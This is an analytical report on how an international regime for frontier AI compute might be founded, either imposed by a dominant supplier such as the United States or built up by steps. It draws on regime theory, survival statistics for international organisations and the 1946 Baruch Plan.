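# Founding an international regime for frontier AI compute: imposition by a dominant power or growth by steps

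## What a compute regime is, and the ways one can be founded

In AI policy, "compute" means the specialised chips that AI systems run on and the data centres where companies install them by the thousand. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, need very large amounts of compute, and they depend on a supply chain in which a handful of companies do the hardest work. An international regime for compute would be a set of rules, procedures and bodies that states and firms expect one another to respect when they make, sell or use this hardware. Such regimes already exist for trade and nuclear materials, but compute has only pieces of one, such as the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

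A state or company that dominates the supply of compute might set a regime's first rules and dictate terms that others accept because refusing would leave them worse off. The rules might instead grow over years out of national laws, agreements among a few states, and bodies that nobody planned as parts of one system. Whether a dominant supplier can found a regime is a separate question from whether its rules would last as long as rules built up by steps. In *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of research on regimes, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) likewise separate how regimes form from what determines whether they continue.

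The questions are timely because compute is concentrated in one country now and may not stay so. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. They expect the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on such clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of American GDP. But they call the lead fragile, because electricity and permits are getting harder to obtain in the United States and the Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014. If they are right, a founder that relies on its lead in compute has limited time to use it. They also put Chinese production of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of the American level in 2025 and only 1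 to 2 percent in 2026, however, which suggests that the time is not about to run out.

### Why compute is a candidate for governance

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and pass on and therefore hard for a government to restrict, whereas compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) built the standard case for governing compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and they name four properties that make the hardware a good point of intervention.

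Compute is detectable, because a large training run often takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips. It is also quantifiable, because engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and know how many a given chip can do per second. Finally, several of the steps in making the chips can each be carried out by only a few companies.

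The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's AI chips together matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors and drew over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates. It aims to count chips that suppliers have delivered, and explains that these may not yet be running in a data centre. Outsiders can therefore estimate the total fairly well without anyone's permission, but a regime would need to know where particular chips are and what they are doing, which would require reports or inspections.

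Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance has limits. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. This last problem matters most for a founder whose power depends on controlling supply, because each use of that control gives others more reason to escape it. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, add that compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they disagreed about which measures would be desirable.

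### Who holds the supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny others access. The compute supply chain has several, in different countries.

Chip design is mostly American. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent. That share may fall, since Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all paying for chips designed around their own workloads, and servers with such custom chips are expected to make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. This shift would seriously weaken a company that hoped to set rules for the world, but it changes little for Washington, because the customers leaving Nvidia are American too. According to Epoch AI, five designers supply the large majority of the world's AI compute (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and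 Huawei), and only Huawei is Chinese.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells machines that use it. Other chipmaking equipment comes mainly from Japan, the United States and the Netherlands.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication, the manufacture of the chips themselves. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). For the whole of 2025 its share was 69.9 percent, up from 64.4 percent a year earlier, and Samsung came second with 7.2 percent (Focus Taiwan, March 2026). These shares cover contract chipmaking of every kind, including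 chips for phones and household electronics, and they depend on how the analyst defines the market. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a wider definition that includes companies making their own non-memory chips, and he forecasts a TSMC share of 44 percent for 2026.

Both percentages cover more than AI chips, and TSMC's position in AI chips alone looks stronger. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC makes the custom chips of all five of the big American companies that design them. TSMC also has little spare capacity for new customers, and supply is short across the industry, so a buyer it turned away could not simply take its order elsewhere. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the record revenue of the ten largest contract chipmakers partly to continuing supply constraints in the advanced processes that AI processors need.

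An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The data centres are at the end of the chain. The American share is almost three-quarters, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's at 14 percent and the European Union's below 5 percent. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the next largest owners at the end of 2025. Location and ownership give different kinds of control. The government of the country where a data centre stands can tax, inspect and regulate it, while the foreign company that runs it usually decides which models it holds and when they get updates.

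The United States has what political scientists would call predominance in chip design and data centres, meaning a lead in a needed resource that others cannot soon make up. It has no such lead in lithography or fabrication. Even a regime imposed by the United States would therefore begin with an agreement with the governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, or at least with pressure on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a loose coalition of democracies largely for this reason. They also suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of global AI infrastructure could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline, which would give smaller holders something to bargain with.

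### What the rules could cover

A compute regime could apply at any of several points between the chip factory and the finished AI system. It could govern sales, by requiring a licence to export advanced chips or by keeping an international register of who owns them. It could require cloud companies and AI developers to report large data centres and the amount of computation used in training. It could also set limits on training runs, usually through a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation in FLOP above which legal duties apply, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. Sastry and colleagues also describe stricter measures: chips with a physical limit on how many others they can connect to, and "multiparty control", under which a risky training run could go ahead only if more than one party agreed. Finally, a regime could cover how compute is used, by monitoring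 what kind of work a data centre is doing without exposing its customers' data. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, some of these ideas were in trials and others still needed basic research.

The choice among them affects who can found the regime. A government that controls a chokepoint can enforce a rule on sales mostly by itself, since it can withhold the goods. But it cannot see inside a foreign data centre that already has its chips unless the owner or the host government lets it. A regime therefore depends more on the continuing cooperation of those it regulates as it moves from controlling sales towards controlling use.

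### Spontaneous, negotiated and imposed regimes

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how regimes are founded, mainly in trade, money, the oceans and arms control. Most of them start from the distinction Oran Young drew in *Regime dynamics* (1982) between spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders.

A spontaneous regime arises when people's expectations converge without anyone setting out to make a rule. For example, pedestrians in a crowded station tend to sort themselves into two streams, one in each direction, and newcomers can soon see which side to walk on. A negotiated regime comes from bargaining, as when four flatmates argue over the cleaning and then agree on a rota. An imposed regime is one that a powerful party prefers and gets the others to accept. For example, a landlord gives every tenant the same lease, with a ban on pets, and the tenants sign it because there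 are few other flats in town.

The lease also shows the limits of an imposing party's power. The landlord's leverage is what a tenant would lose by refusing to sign, which depends on what else there is to rent. When a new block opens across the road, the landlord can no longer ask for as much. For a state that needs compute, the alternatives are home-made chips, smuggled chips or a rival supplier. An imposed regime can also benefit those who accept it. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, point out that a leading power sometimes supplies rules that are good for everyone and that nobody else would have provided.

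Levy and colleagues treat the three descriptions as tools of analysis and expect most actual regimes to contain something of each. Diplomats who bargain over a treaty rely on shared understandings that nobody negotiated, and the stronger states' power affects the bargaining. The mixture also changes over time. In Levy and colleagues' account, imposition is of limited use once a regime has to work from day to day, and powerful states sometimes achieve more by helping weaker ones carry out the rules than by threatening them. A compute regime could combine all three if Washington set the first conditions for buying chips, allied governments bargained over exemptions, and companies gradually adopted, without a formal agreement, a common way of reporting their training runs.

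"Incremental" describes how a regime is put together, piece by piece over years, so it is not a fourth item on Young's list. Each piece may have a different origin. One government may impose a law on companies at home, several governments may negotiate an agreement, and a technical standard may spread because engineers find it convenient. Levy and colleagues describe a related kind, the evolutionary regime, which contains a procedure for revising its own rules. The two kinds overlap, but a dominant founder could write such a procedure into an imposed regime on its first day, and a collection of national laws may have no common procedure.

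The gradual route may take too long. Frontier AI developers replace their leading models several times a year, while Levy and colleagues found that states needed two decades or more to agree on some regimes, including those for Antarctica and the protection of the northern fur seal.

### Four tests of stability

In this report, a stable regime is one that keeps its members, compliance and purpose when power or technology shifts. This is narrower than a stable world. In *Theories of International Regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) warn against confusing the two, citing the Bretton Woods monetary system, whose commitment to fixed exchange rates produced chaos in the currency markets in the late 1960s. Four tests help apply the narrower definition.

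The test of membership is whether the states and firms that the rules depend on join and stay. The number of members is a poor guide, particularly for compute. A regime that kept a hundred governments but lost the Netherlands, and so no longer covered ASML's machines, would be in worse trouble than one that lost fifty states with no advanced chips.

Compliance means that members follow the rules when it is inconvenient, since obeying a convenient rule proves very little. Levy and colleagues offer some practical signs of compliance: clear violations are the exception, the injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and the violators do not deny that the rules exist. They use the term "dead letter" regime for a written agreement that nobody expects anyone to follow.

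A compute regime looks weakest on the test of adapting to new technology, because improvements in algorithms can make a FLOP threshold meaningless within a few years. But a regime that starts weak can be strengthened later. Levy and colleagues judged the first international measures to protect the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic grossly inadequate, yet in each case the members tightened the rules as scientists learned more about the problem.

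The last test is whether a regime survives its founder's decline or change of mind. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived a decline. The United States took the lead in building it in the 1940s, when the US economy was far larger than the others. Japan and Western Europe had caught up by the 1970s, and the agreement held through the economic crises that followed. A change of mind may be harder to withstand, because the founder still has the power to enforce the rules but stops using it for that purpose or uses it against them. Levy and colleagues accept that a deep change in the domestic politics of a major member can bring institutions down, and cite Nazi Germany, which dropped almost all the international commitments of the Weimar Republic.

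A regime can pass one of these tests while failing another. In the 1970s governments broke some GATT rules more often while also extending the agreement to new subjects through the Tokyo Round of negotiations. Observers disagreed about whether the regime's purpose was intact. Haggard and Simmons report that Susan Strange and other scholars thought governments' selective protection of home industries was undoing the regime's basic premises, whereas John Ruggie thought the same practices were consistent with an older bargain between free trade and social stability at home. Haggard and Simmons were uneasy with Ruggie's reading because hardly any government would ever abandon such a broad norm, so an analyst who adopts it will tend to find continuity in every case.

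## Why imposed regimes might last or collapse

The GATT's survival was hard to explain under hegemonic stability theory, an influential account of regimes at the time. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, defines the theory as the view that strong regimes develop more easily when one state, the hegemon, holds most of the power. On this view, a state with a large enough lead can found a regime, but the regime should weaken as the lead shrinks. Most of the theory's critics accept that a hegemon can found a regime but deny that the regime has to decline along with it.

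### The hegemon as provider and as enforcer

The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the first version of the theory in *The World in Depression* (1973). He treated a stable world economy as a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, like a lighthouse. Every state would rather let others provide the good, so it is in short supply unless one state is large enough to gain from providing it alone. Britain was such a state in the late nineteenth century, and the United States became one in the middle of the twentieth. Trade was unusually open in both periods, but two cases are weak evidence for a general law.

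Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) belongs to the realist tradition, which holds that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests. Those institutions therefore change when power shifts or when the powerful want something else. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, notes that realists allow for a delay, because decisions take time and effort and governments do not constantly reconsider their interests. An imposed regime could therefore look stable for some years after the power behind it had gone.

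Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, calls these the "benevolent" and "coercive" strands of the theory and points out that their implications differ. A benevolent hegemon bears the cost itself, so smaller states have little reason to leave. A coercive hegemon makes smaller states pay, so they are likely to look for a way out. Both strands assume that the good at stake is public and that states cannot organise to supply it together.

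Snidal doubted the assumption about organising, because a few states might do together what the hegemon used to do alone. Suppose inspections of the world's data centres cost 12 a year. A hegemon that gains 20 from them will pay for them by itself. If its power declines, and three middling powers each gain 5 from the inspections, none will pay 12 alone, but all three benefit if they pay 4 each. If one drops out, the other two would have to pay 6 each for a gain of 5, so they would stop as well. Each of the three has a good reason to stay, because it can see that its own exit would end the inspections. With thirty states this reason is much weaker, because each can hope that the inspections will continue without its contribution.

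In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not vanish when a hegemon declines, but they found his argument unsound and built a different model to support the same conclusion. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a small group of great powers may together be strong enough to contain a global crisis, but that they also need an institution that shapes their behaviour, since otherwise they will distrust one another and break agreements when it suits them.

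The governments that control the chokepoints in the compute supply chain are a small group of this kind, and the other members would easily notice if the Netherlands or Taiwan left. Compute only partly fits the public-good assumption. Access to chips is not a public good, because suppliers can deny it to particular countries. Safety from a dangerous AI system is much closer to one, because a country that did nothing to prevent a disaster would still benefit if others prevented it. A founder that controls chips can require countries to contribute to safety in return for access. The coercive strand is therefore more relevant to compute, and whether the regime lasts depends heavily on what members would lose by leaving.

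### Why a regime may outlive its founder's lead

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that American dominance had helped to create the postwar trade and monetary regimes. But he argued that states can maintain a regime under less favourable conditions than they need to create one, so a regime can outlast the decline of the hegemon that helped create it.

He argues that governments that would both gain from an agreement often fail to reach it because each suspects that the other knows more than it admits, much as a buyer distrusts the seller of a used car. A working regime reduces this suspicion by giving members standards by which to judge one another and by bringing together officials, who get to know their counterparts and sometimes even see their confidential papers. Replacing the regime would mean repeating the work of building it, so members may keep one that none of them would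 design the same way today.

Keohane borrows a model from Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how small groups of firms collude. In the model, communication and cooperation reinforce each other, and the group settles at either a high level of both or a low one. Conditions have to be very good for the group to reach the high level, but once there, it can stay even if they get a good deal worse. A hegemon can bring a group to the high level, and so can a sudden crisis. Keohane's example of the latter is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up after the oil shock of 1973–74.

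Keohane also asks why a government would obey a rule that hurts it. If makers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas that break GATT rules, the government may refuse because it expects trouble on other issues, for example when it wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors. Formal punishment plays only a small part. When Keohane wrote, members had used the GATT's provisions for retaliation just once, and ineffectively. A reputation for breaking promises does more harm, because it hurts the government that broke them by making its later agreements harder to get.

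Keohane writes that if the world had only one regime, a self-interested government would stop complying once a feasible alternative served it better. In practice, governments hold back because a breach in one field damages their position in others. A compute regime that stood alone would therefore be less protected against breaches than one its members had tied to trade and defence. A founder that merely refuses to sell chips to certain countries, without shared reports or regular meetings, also builds up few of the benefits that, in Keohane's account, sustain regimes.

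Keohane's argument applies better to a founder that declines than to one that changes its mind. The United States for some years followed monetary rules that restricted it, then broke them unilaterally on 15 August 1971. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), Keohane recalls having predicted that American "egoism" would make the country less willing to invest in leadership. The habits and contacts he describes discourage a founder from turning against its own regime, but they may not deter a government that is indifferent to its reputation.

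### Losers who join and founders who bind themselves

In Keohane's account, governments join regimes because they expect to gain, but Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes governments that join and end up worse off. A powerful group of states can go ahead with a new arrangement by themselves, which may remove the status quo that the others were content with. An outsider must then choose between joining and being left out, and it may well join even though it would have preferred that the arrangement had never been created.

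A country might value being able to buy chips freely at 10. Its suppliers then form a club and sell only to members, who must accept inspections. If membership is worth 6 to the country and exclusion is worth 2, it will join without being threatened, and its signature will look like consent even though it is 4 worse off than before. Such discontent does not necessarily bring down a regime, because the earlier arrangement is gone and a resentful member may have nothing to return to. But the member will be interested in any new supplier that offers it a deal worth more than 6.

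G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war, and could dictate terms, may accept limits on its own power because its lead will not last. By tying itself to institutions that give weaker states a voice and make it harder for the leader to dominate or abandon them, it gives up some gains now in return for an order that those states will still accept when its power has declined. His leading example is the American-led settlement after 1945.

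Gruber's founder can do without goodwill as long as its club is the only source of what members need, while Ikenberry's seeks goodwill in case the club stops being the only source. For a state with a large lead in compute, the choice between these approaches depends on how long it expects the lead to last and on whether others would believe its promises. Keohane notes that although American officials complain about leaks, foreigners can judge the commitments of an open government better than those of a closed one. But they can also see when an open government is too divided to keep its commitments.

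### Harder bargaining over longer deals

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two problems. States must first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then each must keep to it even when it could gain in the short run by cheating. Earlier theorists concentrated on the second problem and argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with one another for a long time, since each can punish a cheat later. Fearon agrees, but he shows that the same expectation can make the bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms if the agreement will bind them for decades.

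In his model, two states choose between deal x, which favours one of them, and deal y, which favours the other. Both values lie between 0 and 1, and either deal is better for both states than none. Each state waits for the other to give in, which costs them c1 and c2 a year. They discount the future at a yearly rate r, so a low r means that they care a lot about it. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait is

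(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

The wait is longer when the two deals are further apart, and shorter when having no deal is more costly. It also lengthens as the discount rate r falls, because the better deal is then worth more and a year's delay matters less. In an example of Fearon's, x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 percent. At 2 percent, the expected wait is five years. These figures describe the slowest of the outcomes the model allows.

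Real negotiators can usually compromise, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer on whether his result still holds when they can. Trade talks have still often resembled his model. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

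A powerful enough founder may be able to shorten the wait for a deal, since the state that loses less without one can hold out longer and tends to get its way. But the founder may also prefer to have no deal for now. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Washington thought it could outlast Moscow and get better terms later. A government with a growing lead in compute could reason the same way and decide not to found a regime.

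One-sided terms can also become harder to enforce over time. Fearon shows that a lopsided agreement between equals is harder to enforce than a balanced one, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. A weak state accepts such terms because it would be worse off without a deal. A country that cannot make advanced chips is weak in this sense, but each chip factory it builds makes it less so, and rules it once obeyed may become unenforceable.

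Tingley, in later work in the spirit of Fearon's, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. This gives a rival that cares about the future more reason to choose a wasteful conflict now. A founder that saw its lead in chips slipping might therefore press its advantage while it could, the opposite of what Ikenberry recommends.

Fearon also expects states to bargain seriously only over rules they think they can monitor. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and arms control talks were mostly propaganda, especially on the American side. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 dealt with nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect for itself. Fearon cites an argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states make agreements only as deep as they expect they can enforce, so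 a good record of compliance may mean that the rules require little.

Growth by steps may avoid some of the hard bargaining, because each step commits states to less and for a shorter time, and Fearon's model predicts quicker agreement on short-lived deals. But if governments see a small first step as the template for everything that follows, they will bargain over it as if it were the whole regime.

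### An illustration of when a member leaves

All these arguments bear on a member's decision to stay or leave. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the arguments fit together.

A country's access to chips through the regime (A) is worth 10 a year. Leaving would bring a penalty (P) worth 2 a year, such as lost trade. The benefits that Keohane describes start at zero and grow by 1 each year. The rules impose a burden (B), in the form of inspections and forgone training runs. Outside the regime the country could get chips worth 1 a year at the start, and this outside option grows by 1.5 each year as its own industry improves. After t years it stays as long as

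10 + 2 + t − B ≥ 1 + 1.5t

which is the same as t ≤ 2 × (11 − B). With a burden of 9, the country leaves after 4 years, when staying and leaving are both worth 7. With a burden of 3 it leaves after 16 years, when both are worth 25. The table shows what happens when the outside option grows at other speeds.

| Burden of the rules | Outside option grows by 1 a year | Grows by 1.5 a year | Grows by 2 a year |
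|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | stays | leaves after 4 years | leaves after 2 years |
| 6 | stays | leaves after 10 years | leaves after 5 years |
| 3 | stays | leaves after 16 years | leaves after 8 years |

If access and the penalty are fixed, whether a regime lasts depends on the burden of its rules and how fast the outside option grows, regardless of who founded it. An imposed regime with light rules outlasts a negotiated one with heavy rules. But even a regime with heavy rules lasts if the outside option grows no faster than the benefits of membership.

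The way a regime is founded can still affect the numbers. A founder that dictates terms may set a heavier burden than members would have agreed to, whereas one that follows Ikenberry will keep it lighter. Gruber's founder makes the outside option worse at the start. If the founder later doubles the penalty to 4, the country with a burden of 9 should stay for eight years instead of four. But if the harsher treatment also drives that country to develop chips faster, so that its outside option grows by 2 a year, it leaves after four years anyway.

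A light burden may also be too weak to prevent the harm the regime exists to stop. If only rules with a burden of at least 6 would stop a dangerous training run, the regime with a burden of 3 keeps its member for sixteen years but provides no protection. A burden of 6 provides protection for ten years, and a burden of 9 for only four. Starting with a light burden and raising it later does not solve this problem by itself. A regime that begins at 3 and reaches 6 within ten years still loses this member after the tenth year, unless the lighter early period has produced extra benefits or slowed the search for alternatives.

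The example leaves out cheating. A member could stay in the regime to get chips while quietly ignoring the rules, so continued membership would not show compliance.

### How long international organisations survive

The statistical studies cover international organisations, which are a narrower category than regimes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. Of the 561 she traced that were founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them ended within their first decade. The average leaves out the surviving organisations, so it understates how long an organisation is likely to last. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

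An organisation's rules can outlast it. Successors took over some or all of the functions of 61 of the defunct organisations, and 40 merged with other bodies or were absorbed by them. Another 48 fell into disuse, often without any formal decision to close them.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a given feature raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending at any moment, given that it still exists. Organisations with global membership and broad purposes survived better. Technical and scientific organisations ended less often than others, while security organisations ended more often, usually during geopolitical upheaval and without a replacement. A compute organisation would do technical work for a security purpose, so it is hard to say which pattern it would follow.

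Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied Cox models to a sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. By the end of the period, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors, 9 had become part of other organisations and 89 still existed. Organisations with more than 50 staff were significantly less likely to die. No other variable had a significant effect, including clauses on withdrawal, amendment and majority voting. A revision procedure in its founding treaty might help a compute regime adapt better to new technology, but this result gives little reason to think the procedure would help the regime survive.

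The finding on staff needs some caution. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They coded an organisation without exact numbers as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small because they left few records, which would exaggerate the link between size and survival. Debre and Dijkstra also acknowledge that major powers may invest in the organisations they want to keep, in which case a large secretariat could be a sign of support more than a cause of survival.

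Their study also comes close to testing hegemonic stability theory. They measured how power was distributed among an organisation's members, to capture the effect of a declining hegemon, and found that it did not significantly explain either death or replacement. This counts against the theory. But their index of power combines military spending and personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and population, so it would not show whether a member controlled a chokepoint that the others depended on.

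Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019) that geopolitics mattered more than domestic nationalism in why states leave international organisations. States were more likely to withdraw when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when others had withdrawn before them. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines the consequences through a survival analysis of withdrawals between 1815 and 2014. The exit of a single member did not generally affect an organisation's risk of death, but the risk rose with the share of members that left. Organisations tended to survive the exit of a regional hegemon, and many of these hegemons later returned, often after reforms. Fearon's theory plausibly explains this, since a powerful state can use its exit to renegotiate the terms.

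One member's exit can still end an organisation that cannot do its work without that member. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) gives the example of Germany, which withdrew on 14 November 1936 from the conventions behind the international river commissions for the Danube, the Elbe, the Oder and the Rhine. The Danube, Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, though nobody officially dissolved them.

Neither Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset nor Debre and Dijkstra's records whether a dominant state imposed an organisation or its members negotiated it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded the number of members, the rules for joining, the mandate, the scope and the region. Debre and Dijkstra coded the content of founding treaties but not the power relations behind them. The findings on withdrawal do not separate imposed from negotiated organisations either. These statistics therefore cannot show whether imposed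 rules last as long as others. Both datasets also cover only international organisations, so they leave out much of what a compute regime might consist of, such as a patchwork of national laws or an export control that one government enforces by itself.

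## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an offer made from a nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its government's proposal that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the technology everywhere, including in the United States. This is the clearest attempt to found a regime for a new technology while one state's lead was at its height. The Soviet Union refused and the regime was never created, so the case shows how a founder with an enormous lead can fail at the start, but not whether such a regime would have been stable.

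In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about AI and similar technologies. They relied mostly on American history, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that the American and British nuclear lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They also doubted that the United States could monopolise the raw materials. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a plan to put before it.

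### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The committee responsible for the plan, chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had to teach the others how atomic energy worked before they could write anything. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed much more than a ban checked by inspectors. Acheson's committee agreed that a body with only police powers had little hope of controlling states that ran their own atomic industries.

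The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and every plant that could produce material for bombs. Governments and companies could still run power stations and do research, using fuel from the authority and under its licence. The authority's exclusive ownership would make inspection easier. An inspector who found anyone else running a plant that could produce bomb material would know it was a violation, without having to work out the owner's intentions as they would if countries could lawfully run such plants. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

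The line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on "denaturing", adding an isotope to reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Doubts arose almost at once, and the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that by 9 April 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had convened scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was speculative and never worked out. Without it, much more of the civilian industry would have counted as dangerous.

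Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets out the consultants' plan for the transition. They accepted that the monopoly could not last and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The authority would first take control of raw materials, then of industrial production, and finally of work on explosives. The United States would also reveal its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year bomb programme.

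The United States could keep making bombs after the authority opened, and the committee left for later the decision on when it would stop. Many of the plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition. The consultants wrote that if the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the report's proposed international authority and its control of dangerous activities. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that he left much of the mining and refining to private industry.

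Baruch's main addition to the earlier report was punishment. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied for enforcement more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties that no great power could block. The United Nations Charter allowed punishment only if all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed, so the Soviet Union could have blocked punishment of itself or an ally. Baruch argued there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

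The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only when an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch gave no date and did not say who would judge whether the system was adequate.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. It put American disarmament at the beginning.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
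|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The authority owns and runs them, including all mining and refining | The authority owns or manages them, but private firms keep much of the mining and refining | States keep them but promise not to make or use bombs |
| First step | Control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Destruction of all bombs |
| End of the American arsenal | At a late stage, with no date | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
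| Response to violations | Other states take counter-measures, alone or together | Immediate punishment without a veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, follows the later talks through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

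At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it was the Commission that had twelve members. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Token debate continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

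### Why the monopoly did not bring consent

The order of concessions made the plan very unattractive to the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. The Baruch Plan required them to give up both at once, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and withdrawn with little to lose.

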